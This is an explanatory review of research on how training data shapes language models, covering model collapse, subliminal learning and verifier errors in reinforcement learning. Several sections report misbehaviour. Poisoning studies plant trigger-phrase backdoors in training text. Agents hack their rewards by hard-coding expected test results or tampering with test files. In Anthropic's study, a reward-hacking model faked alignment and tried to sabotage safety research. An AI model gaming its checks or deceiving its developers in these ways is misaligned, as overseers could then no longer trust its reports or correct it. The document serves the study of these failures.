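Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that clean test results like these can be misleading. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when they asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned with 20% insecure code in the training data, and some were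 misaligned even with 5%.

A model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the insecure code. In another experiment, every fish recipe in the training data contained poison and every other recipe was safe. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

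The good examples in these mixtures taught the model to behave well in most situations, but did not cover the situation in which it had learned to behave badly. Wang and colleagues used secure code, which did cover that situation and so may have repaired more of the damage than conversations would, but they did not run Dubiński and colleagues' test. Dilution still lowered the rate of misconduct, even on prompts that resembled the bad data.

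Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit using data with no wrong answers. They trained a small model on problems about greatest common divisors. In some examples, a user proposed a correct answer and asked the assistant to confirm it. The model got better at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers, including on medical questions. The team then added examples in which the assistant corrects a user's mistake. The model stopped agreeing with wrong answers about divisors when these corrections were about divisors, but not when they were about capital cities.

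In a separate experiment with bad medical advice, mixing in about 300 examples of good conduct did not prevent emergent misalignment. Giving those examples enough weight to prevent it made the model worse at the task it was meant to learn. A KL penalty for changing the model's answers to the same prompts worked better but did not remove the trade-off.

The clearest evidence that more clean data can fail to dilute bad examples comes from deliberate sabotage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who plant documents in a model's training text. These documents teach the model to produce gibberish when a particular phrase appears and to behave normally otherwise. The team trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more than 20 times as much clean text for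 the largest as for the smallest.

The attack worked on every size of model with 250 planted documents, but 100 were too few. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to attack. If the necessary number stays constant, larger training sets make an attack easier, because they offer more places to plant the same few documents. The team found the same pattern when it tuned existing models to refuse harmful requests and planted examples of compliance with requests that contained a certain phrase. These experiments don't show whether the number stays constant for much larger models or more complicated behaviour.

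Randomly wrong labels do less harm as data accumulates because correct labels for similar cases outnumber them. Here the clean documents don't contain the phrase, so the model's only evidence of what should follow it comes from the planted documents, whether the rest of the collection has six billion tokens or 260 billion. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text weakened the hidden behaviour, but slowly. Examples that contained the phrase and continued normally would probably work much faster, but a developer would have to know the phrase to write them.

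## What is lost or passed on when a model trains on its own output?

Anthropic had Claude write much of the data used to teach later models good conduct, with the constitution as a guide. Other model-written text enters training sets without such a guide, often through the web. A model that trains on this text can lose some of what earlier models learned from people, and can also pick up those earlier models' habits. A larger dataset slows the losses but does little to keep the model from picking up the habits.

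### Resampling from a fitted model

Suppose someone draws $n$ numbers from a normal distribution, fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draws $n$ numbers from the fit, and repeats this, discarding the old numbers each time. The fitted mean is the average of the sample, so the numbers lie slightly closer to it than to the true mean, and the fitted variance comes out slightly too small. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give the size of this familiar bias: on average, the fitted variance is $(n-1)/n$ of the true one. Every further round shrinks it by the same factor, so after $t$ rounds the expected variance is

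$$\sigma^2\left(1-\frac1n\right)^t$$

| Numbers per round | Expected variance left after 100 rounds | Variance left in a typical (median) run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 98% |

A typical run does worse than the average because percentage changes compound. A 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the starting value, and a few lucky runs pull the average up. The fitted mean also drifts, ending up about 0.8 standard deviations from the true mean after 100 rounds with 100 numbers per round.

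All of this comes from estimation error, so using more data in each round slows it. The expected variance halves after about 69 rounds with 100 numbers per round, and after about 6,900 rounds with 10,000.

Rare cases disappear in a similar way. If one answer in 10,000 contains an unusual word and the next model trains on 10,000 answers, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. Later models in the chain then cannot learn the word. With 100,000 answers, the chance of losing it in that round is about 1 in 22,000.

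### Language models trained on their predecessors

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) gave the first broad demonstration of model collapse, covering simple statistical models, image generators and a language model. The paper also proves that correcting the average bias in the variance does not prevent collapse. With a fixed sample size, the variance still eventually goes to zero, for the same reason that typical runs do worse than the average.

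They distinguish three sources of error. The first, sampling error, is the only one that disappears as the number of samples grows. The second is that the model may be unable to express the data. For example, a single normal distribution cannot fit data with two peaks, however much data there is. On its own, this error occurs only once, because the next model trains on the first model's single-peaked output and can reproduce it exactly. The third is the training procedure, which may favour some solutions over others.

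The language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuned model then wrote a continuation for every passage, and the next generation trained on these continuations. The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model trained on real articles scored 34, down from 115 before fine-tuning. Later generations trained only on generated text did worse by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly, although those models also made twice as many passes over their data.

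Shumailov and colleagues report how successive models continued a prompt about medieval church towers. The first model gave a muddled account of church architecture, and the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Forcing the models not to repeat themselves made later generations worse.

The team probably sped up the losses by generating text with a search for highly probable continuations instead of random sampling, because such a search favours common phrases from the start.

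### Keeping the original data

In most of these experiments, each generation's output replaces the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic because existing data stays on the web after a model is trained. They compared replacing the data with accumulating it, where each model trains on the original data and everything earlier models generated.

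Their theory uses linear regression, which predicts a label as a weighted sum of $d$ inputs. With $T$ examples per round and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the labels, the first model's expected squared error is $\sigma^2 d/(T-d-1)$. The table shows how many times larger the error is in later rounds.

| Training data in each round | Round 10 | Round 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest outputs only, same amount each time | 10 | 100 | None |
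| Latest outputs only, growing amount | 2.9 | 5.2 | None |
| Original data and all outputs so far | 1.55 | 1.63 | $\pi^2/6$, about 1.64 |

When data accumulates across rounds, round $i$ contributes only $1/i$ of the training set, so its noise adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error, and these terms have a finite sum. If the training data is instead purely synthetic and its volume grows each round, round $i$ adds $1/i$. That sum grows slowly but without limit, so generating more data without keeping the original data only delays the damage.

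The team's experiments gave similar results. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Loss rose over the rounds when they replaced the data, and stayed level or fell when they accumulated it. Making the generated text less random made the models deteriorate faster, which supports the suspicion about Shumailov's method. A model of molecules also held steady with accumulated data. For images of faces, the error still rose, but much more slowly than with replaced data, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

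### When more data stops helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier conclusion: even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, larger datasets can stop improving the model. They also analysed linear regression, but they assumed that the synthetic labels follow a slightly different rule from the real ones. Let $p$ be the synthetic share, $c^2$ the average squared gap between the two rules, and $n$ the total number of examples. With many examples per input, the error is approximately

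$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

The fitted model converges to a weighted average of the two rules, a fraction $p$ of the way from the real rule to the synthetic one. More data shrinks only the first term. If $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ are both 1, a synthetic share of 10% keeps the error above 0.01, which the first term reaches at 100 examples per input. A share of 1% keeps it above 0.0001, which the first term reaches at 10,000 examples per input. The 1% claim is therefore correct in this model, but the remaining error is tiny unless the synthetic data is very poor.

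In tests on handwritten digits, Dohmatob and colleagues saw improvement level off as predicted. With a 124-million-parameter language model, synthetic stories slowed improvement. The team expected improvement to stop eventually but did not observe that. They also considered giving the synthetic examples less weight, and with enough real data, the best weight was close to zero.

The two teams disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about the generator. In Gerstgrasser's theory, the first model's only fault is sampling error, so its outputs get closer to real data as $T$ grows. In Dohmatob's, the synthetic data has a fixed, systematic error. Gerstgrasser's team also asks whether error stays bounded over many rounds, while Dohmatob's asks whether it keeps falling as the dataset grows.

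Neither theory shows that unchecked outputs add knowledge. After 100 rounds of accumulation, Gerstgrasser's model has 100 times as much data and 63% more error than at the start. The same amount of real data would have cut the error by about 99%.

Some of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In one experiment with an image generator, error doubled over five rounds and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it counted any increase as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

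Schaeffer, who also worked on Gerstgrasser's paper, and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic decline is unlikely in practice because developers keep their old data, add new data and filter both. In a simple model of resampling, the number of rounds before only one outcome remains grows in proportion to the amount of data, so at the scale of the web it could take trillions of rounds. They expect trained models to lose rare material much sooner, but say that nobody knows how much or how fast. The loss may mostly affect minority groups.

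### Fresh, rewritten and checked data

Later theory supports much of the optimistic view, but only under certain conditions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that maximum likelihood can avoid collapse when data accumulates, even as the share of real data approaches zero, if the model meets standard assumptions and there are enough samples. It also constructs artificial cases that violate these assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly.

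Turgeman and Tirer add new real data in every round, mixed with synthetic data that nobody can tell apart from it. They fit a normal distribution to everything collected so far. If $r_t$ is the real share of the batch in round $t$ and all batches are the same size, the fit converges to the truth exactly when

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac{r_t}{t}=\infty$$

Any constant share of real data satisfies this, even 1%. The generator keeps improving as real data arrives, so the gap closes and Dohmatob's floor does not appear, but the gap may close very slowly. Cutting the mean's squared error to a tenth takes about ten times as many rounds if real data makes up more than half of each batch, and about 100,000 times as many if it makes up 10%.

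A model can even train entirely on another model's output without collapsing. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. A model collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from a model with no stable source of data, but it avoids collapse if all its training data traces back only to stable sources.

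The largest experiment suggests that the kind of synthetic text matters as much as its share. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on web pages, web pages rewritten by another model, generated textbook chapters, or mixes of these. With large data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds original pages reached a given loss with a fifth to a tenth of the training needed with web pages alone. Training on rewritten pages alone was no better than training on web pages, and training on textbook chapters alone was clearly worse.

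Rewriting a web page keeps information that a person put there, whereas a textbook generated from a few keywords has to draw on what the generator learned in training. The web pages were also unfiltered, so part of the gain may come from cleaning them up, and the gain might have been smaller against a carefully filtered collection. Kang and colleagues tested only one round of training on synthetic text, so their results don't show what happens over many generations.

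Checking the outputs can bring in information that the generator lacks. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) analyses this for linear regression. Suppose a model estimates 20 coefficients from 2,000 real examples, giving a squared error of about 0.01 (20/2,000). It then labels new inputs, with random noise added to each label, and a second model trains on the result. Without a check, the second model inherits the error of 0.01 and adds a little of its own. Generating more labels removes only the added part.

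If a checker accepts a label only when it is within $\delta$ of the truth, the random noise in the accepted labels tends to cancel the first model's error. When $\delta$ is well below the noise level and enough labels pass, halving $\delta$ divides the inherited error by about 16. If the noise is too small, the checker mostly accepts cases that the model already gets right, so little improves. A stricter check can also make the result worse when training updates only some of the coefficients, partly because fewer labels pass. Sheen and Zhou assume a checker that never makes mistakes, which is rarely available for reinforcement learning.

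### Where the goblins came from

A larger dataset reduces sampling error but does not weaken a habit that training rewards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such habit in the company's own models. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in a check of the model's verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

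The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found a pattern. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as common per response in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

OpenAI then examined its reinforcement learning by comparing answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the creature answers higher. OpenAI wanted to encourage playful language, but the reward it used as a proxy unintentionally favoured creature metaphors.

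The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but creature words also became more common without them. During training, the rates with and without the instructions rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI also found "goblin" or "gremlin" in many of the examples it had used for supervised training of GPT-5.5, the next model. The habit extended to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

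From these measurements, the company inferred that the habit spread from Nerdy answers to others, and that reusing the model's outputs as training data reinforced it. In this account, the reward made the model use creature words more often, some of its answers became supervised training examples, and the next round of training made the words more common still.

The evidence for the first step is good. OpenAI measured the reward's preference directly, and the parallel rise would be expected if the habit spread. The evidence for the feedback loop is weaker, because OpenAI did not report training the same model with and without the reused answers, or say how many of the examples contained creatures. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 even though the company never released it with the Nerdy personality. That fits the loop, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause,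 so the reward itself may also have contributed.

More data would not have helped. Suppose a word appears in one of every 10,000 answers, and each generation of training raises its frequency by 175%, as happened with "goblin" after GPT-5.1. After five generations it appears in about 1.6% of answers, whatever the size of the dataset. A small dataset might stop the habit by accident, because 10,000 answers have a 37% chance of not containing the word. Ten million answers would contain it about 1,000 times, so a sample large enough to reliably preserve rare knowledge would preserve this rare mistake too.

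OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned the creatures less often. The company also removed the reward that favoured these mentions and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding assistant, to suppress mentions of goblins.

### Traits that pass through numbers

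Filtering for words works only if the data contains words that reveal the habit. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data that appears to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
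2. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train another copy of the model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

The instruction slightly changes which digits the teacher produces. The student learns to produce similar digits, and the internal change that produces them can also affect what it says about animals. Other researchers found that the effect disappears if training skips the digits on which the teacher and student would have differed. The trait is therefore in the data as a systematic error, though no person reading the lists would notice it.

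Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile in models whose weights are public. They used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small add-on. A preference for cats passed on best with a smaller add-on and a preference for eagles with a larger one, but both passed on less well when the add-on was too small or too large. When the team trained the whole model, the effect disappeared. It did not appear in Llama 3.1 at all.

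The student also needed similar instructions in training and testing to show the trait clearly. Before training, Qwen, an open model, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% when both training and testing used Qwen's default instructions. When the test included no instructions, the figure was 12.9%. A developer who tests a model under only one set of instructions could therefore miss a trait that appears under another.

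Every student in these experiments trained on 10,000 lists, so the experiments don't show how the effect changes with the amount of data. They also don't establish how far the same limits apply to commercial models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's training service, but OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains the models.

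## How accurate must a checker be when a model trains on its own attempts?

A model that trains on its own output can improve if something outside the model grades each attempt. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker grades the attempts, so graded examples are no longer scarce. But an attempt counts as successful whenever the checker accepts it, and real checkers make mistakes.

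### Marking a group of attempts

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a common version of RLVR called GRPO. One round works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, say eight.
2. The checker marks each answer 1 or 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average mark from each answer's mark and divides by the standard deviation of the marks. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
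4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of the eight answers pass, the average mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73, and each failing answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

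The procedure ignores how an answer got its mark. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used Claude to judge 2,000 solutions by a mathematics model and reports that 26.28% of those with a correct final answer had flawed reasoning. A checker that compares only final answers gives these flawed solutions full marks, which is a mistake if the designers want sound reasoning, but not if they only want the answer.

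### Random mistakes

Suppose the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $a$, its false-positive rate, and rejects a correct one with probability $b$, its false-negative rate. Suppose too that nothing else about the answer affects these chances. A correct answer then gets an average mark of $1-b$ and a wrong one gets $a$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - a - b$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. If a share $w$ of the model's answers is wrong, the average mark is $(1-b) - Jw$. A correct answer therefore beats the average by $Jw$, and a wrong one falls short of it by $J(1-w)$. With a perfect checker, $J$ is 1, so random mistakes multiply both margins by $J$. If the checker reverses a share $r$ of all marks, $J$ is $1-2r$, the same factor by which random slips shrink raters' preferences.

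A checker that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones has a $J$ of 0.6. When half of the answers are wrong, a correct one beats the average by 0.3 instead of 0.5, so training still moves in the right direction. Rad and colleagues describe its speed with the equation

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(w)$ is the standard deviation of the marks. Solving it for this checker shows that going from 50% to 90% correct takes 1.9 times as long as with a perfect checker, and going from 50% to 99% takes 3.8 times as long. Accuracy approaches 100% either way, so more attempts make up for the checker's mistakes.

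If the checker accepts 60% of wrong answers and rejects 50% of correct ones, $J$ is −0.1. Wrong answers then score above average, so training makes them more common. By the same equation, accuracy falls from 50% to 10% in about 12 times as long as a perfect checker would take to raise it from 50% to 90%. Training on more attempts brings accuracy closer to zero. When Rad and colleagues trained a model to write Python with different amounts of random error in the checker, the model's accuracy on new problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when $J$ was negative.

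A KL penalty changes this result. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{J/\lambda}$, compared with $e^{1/\lambda}$ for a perfect checker. If 20% of the model's answers are correct at the start and $\lambda$ is 0.2, a perfect checker can raise that to 97%, but a checker with a $J$ of 0.6 can raise it only to 83%. Training for longer doesn't close the gap, although weakening the penalty does.

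A model can also learn at different speeds from two checkers with the same $J$. Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 attempts are correct. A checker whose only mistake is accepting 20% of wrong answers rewards 190 wrong answers along with the 50 correct ones. A checker whose only mistake is rejecting 20% of correct answers rewards 40 correct answers and no wrong ones. Both have a $J$ of 0.8, but the equation gives 2.2 times faster learning with the second, because its marks vary less. When 95% of answers are correct, learning is faster with the first. So on hard problems, a checker that is too strict is usually better than one that is too lenient.

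### Reversing the marks

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, tested how much random error training can tolerate. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the marks for randomly chosen questions, so that every wrong answer earned 1 and every correct one earned 0. With 40% of questions reversed, which makes $J$ 0.2, the model's score on the MATH-500 test still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% with correct marks. With 50% reversed, training collapsed.

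The model may have tolerated so much error because it had little left to learn. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "First, I need to" without checking the answers. The score peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the answers became too long for the model to finish. Rewarding these phrases can't have taught the model much mathematics, so it must already have known how to solve most of the problems.

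Some of the test problems may also have been in the training text of Qwen models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the same model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the random-reward experiment on newly generated calculations. Correct rewards improved the model, but random or incorrect ones produced at most small, unstable gains.

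Gupta and Joshi also report cases where models tolerated random errors less well:

- Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although $J$ was still 0.4.
- Reversing the marks of up to 15% of whole groups cost one model less than 2 points, but reversing 10% of individual marks cost 3.0 to 4.7 points. Lv and colleagues had expected errors in individual marks to matter less.
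- In a study with a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, random errors cost between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. The study left out a standard limit on the size of updates, which may explain part of the loss.

When $J$ is positive, training should therefore improve a model on average, but a particular model may still become unstable or run out of training time.

### How often real checkers are wrong

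The kinds of mistakes a checker makes depend largely on what it compares. According to Gupta and Joshi, programs that compare final answers in mathematics are right at least 99% of the time when they accept an answer, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. Formatting causes many of these rejections. One audit tested four configurations of widely used checkers on answers mathematically identical to the reference answer. The strictest accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%.

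Tests of computer programs more often accept wrong solutions, because they try only some of the possible inputs. An automated attacker found an incorrect solution that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems. Better tests catch some of these mistakes, but tests written by language models can reject correct solutions. In one study, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to fix such gaps were defective in this way.

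Language models used as checkers usually err by accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, one accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, which gives a $J$ of about 0.5. That would be accurate enough to learn from if the mistakes were random, but such a checker may also accept an answer that is only a colon, or a stock opening with no solution after it. In one training run with a checker like this, 94.26% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

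### Mistakes that a model can learn to cause

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random checker errors with systematic ones. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check exactly, and added a rule that made the checker wrong in a chosen way. They used the original, exact checker to measure real accuracy. Each run used up to 32,000 different questions, with four attempts at each.

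They observed four outcomes: training went as well as with an exact checker, reached a similar level later, leveled off too low, or collapsed. The table shows the share of new questions that the trained models answered correctly.

| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
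| Rejects answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, Qwen answered 20.6% of the questions correctly at the same sampling setting, so about that share of ordinary answers passed, while every answer containing the rewarded word passed. Training therefore makes the word more common well before the model learns to add reliably. Once nearly every answer contains the word, all the marks in a group are the same and the model stops learning.

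Accuracy in the meantime depends on what the model tends to write along with the word. Answers that began with "Certainly" usually solved the problem step by step, so accuracy rose for a while and then levelled off. Answers containing "python" tended to be computer code followed by an invented output. The model couldn't run the code, so the number was usually wrong. By rewarding the word, the checker also rewarded this way of answering, and the model lost the ability it had started with.

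To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues trained about 60 models, each with a checker that accepted a different three-word phrase. They also calculated the average advantage an exact checker would have given to answers containing each phrase before training. Two phrases were about equally common at first, with "to the result" in 12.1% of answers and "reason step by" in 12.8%. Answers with "to the result" were better than average, and the model trained to use that phrase ended at 68% accuracy. Answers with "reason step by" were worse than average, and the model trained to use it ended at 2%, repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem.

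The checker's initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of the result. If one wrong answer in ten contains "python", the initial false-positive rate is 10% and $J$ is 0.9, which would be excellent if the errors were random. But the rate rises as the model learns to use the word. At the other extreme, Egashira and colleagues tried a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. Its false-negative rate was close to 100% at first, yet it only delayed learning. Qwen began to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

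In another test, they changed the checker that accepted nearly correct answers so that it accepted only those on one side of the correct value. This removed about half of its false positives but made the results worse, probably because training now pushed every estimate in the same direction.

The damage depends on the model as well as the checker. A version of Qwen that could already follow instructions never wrote "python" in its answers, so the rule that had ruined the other models did not harm it.

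### Auditing a checker before training

A checker's overall error rate is a poor guide, but a more detailed audit may be useful. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why a computer system had allowed or blocked a request. They could calculate exactly which facts had determined each decision, so they could score every explanation correctly and compare that score with those given by flawed checkers.

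Before training, each checker was tested on pairs of prepared explanations to measure how often it chose the worse one. One checker checked only whether the facts in an explanation were enough to determine the decision. It chose the worse explanation in 20.8% of pairs, because adding irrelevant facts never lowered an explanation's score. The model trained with this checker learned to pad its explanations, for example by citing eight facts where three were enough. Its score from the flawed checker reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With an exact checker, the true score rose to an average of 0.871.

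Another checker looked only at whether the final decision was right. It did no better than chance at choosing between explanations, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps because all the answers in a group got the same mark. Together with a short trial run, the audit could predict what kind of failure each checker would cause, but not how much damage, which varied too much between settings. The prepared explanations included padded ones, so the team had already thought of padding, the trick that the model later learned. An audit is less likely to reveal a trick that nobody has thought of.

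Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a checker's marks alone cannot show which accepted answers are wrong, however many marks are recorded. Suppose a checker accepts two answers to a question, but only one is correct. The checker gives the same marks whichever one that is, so the training records would look the same in both cases, even after a billion attempts. Any correction based only on those records would help in one case and do harm in the other. A person or a better checker can supply the missing information by examining some of the accepted answers. In an experiment with a language model, Moya and colleagues used such audits to reduce accepted errors and make correct answers more common.

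A better checker can help a lot even when it is used only occasionally. When Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker for one training step in ten, models that would have levelled off kept improving. Preventing the collapse caused by rewarding the word "python" required the exact checker every second step. The models usually kept using the word but learned to combine it with correct working.

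Designers can also repair a checker after they find a weakness, though others may remain. Gupta and Joshi describe a team that trained a language-model checker to reject tricks that had fooled it. The average number of wrongly accepted answers per training run fell from 655 to 42, but a new search found other tricks that fooled the improved checkers between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Only seven of the surveyed studies tested a defence against exploitable mistakes during reinforcement learning, and each used one task or a few models.

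### Inherited or amplified?

Researchers disagree about where reward hacking in RLVR comes from. Some argue that a trained model inherits it, because even before training the model produced the wrong answers that the checker accepts. Others argue that training amplifies it.

The case for inheritance follows from the exact solution for training with a KL penalty. In that solution, two answers to the same question that both earn a mark of 1 get the same boost, so their relative odds don't change. Suppose 20% of a model's answers to a question pass before training, and a tenth of those are wrong. If training makes nearly all of its answers pass, a tenth of them will still be wrong. Wrong answers that pass will have grown from 2% to about 10% of all answers, but only because passing answers became more common.

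*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) shows why real training can depart from this solution. A model uses the same parameters for every question, so rewarding an answer to one question can make the same answer more likely on others. Training then reinforces that answer further if the checker accepts it on those questions too, and makes it less likely if the checker rejects it.

One experiment used 64 multiplication problems and a tiny model whose answer probabilities could be calculated exactly. On each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. In some runs each problem had a different wrong answer, and in others all 64 problems shared the same one. The checker's false-positive rate was the same in both cases.

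Before training, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer. When all the problems shared one wrong answer, the share after training averaged 16% but ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs. At a higher learning rate, it rose in all ten runs. When the team gave each problem its own copy of the model, sharing a wrong answer no longer made a difference.

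The team then compared two repairs to a checker that accepted two wrong answers on each problem. One wrong answer was specific to the problem, and the other was the same for every problem. Each repair removed one accepted wrong answer per problem, so counting the checker's errors would not have distinguished them. Removing the shared answer left the model with 98.7% accuracy, while removing the specific ones left it with 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the difference grew from 8 points to 38 (95% confidence interval 22 to 55). The checker's marks stayed high after both repairs, so they would not have revealed the model's errors.

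Both sides could be right about different kinds of checker mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, incomplete tests for small programming problems inflated the training reward, but wrong programs that passed did not become more common over 800 steps. Each gap in the tests was specific to one problem. In another study, models could get a reward on every problem by changing the test file. Researchers first trained six models on examples of which 1.2% contained this kind of cheating, and two began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Two of eight models learned to cheat without seeing any examples of it. Li and colleagues propose that such studies disagree because some tricks work on more problems than others, but they have not tested this on language models.

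Inheritance can't explain every failure. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained vision-language models to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward scored the form of a response and strongly favoured refusals. A separate, larger model classified 42.6% of the smallest model's responses as exploiting the reward, compared with 18.3% for a trained model with 16 times as many parameters. But even the larger trained model gave worse responses than before training in 54.9% of comparisons. A reward that also used the reference answer reduced that share to 26.4%.

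### When cheating spreads

Language models now often exploit the checkers used to train and test them. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that write the expected test results directly into their programs or tamper with the tests, sometimes after being explicitly told not to. The habit can spread to other behaviour, so it can affect more than test scores.

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). The team told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in invented documents or in its instructions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's training, where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat. It also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried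 to sabotage safety research, though the tasks had never rewarded any of this.

Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it carried out tasks as an agent. Safety training on more varied situations worked better, as did preventing the cheating. Anthropic also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model still learned to cheat, but largely without the other misconduct. One explanation is that cheating without permission reinforces a rule-breaking persona, much as training on insecure code seems to strengthen a malicious one, while cheating with permission doesn't.

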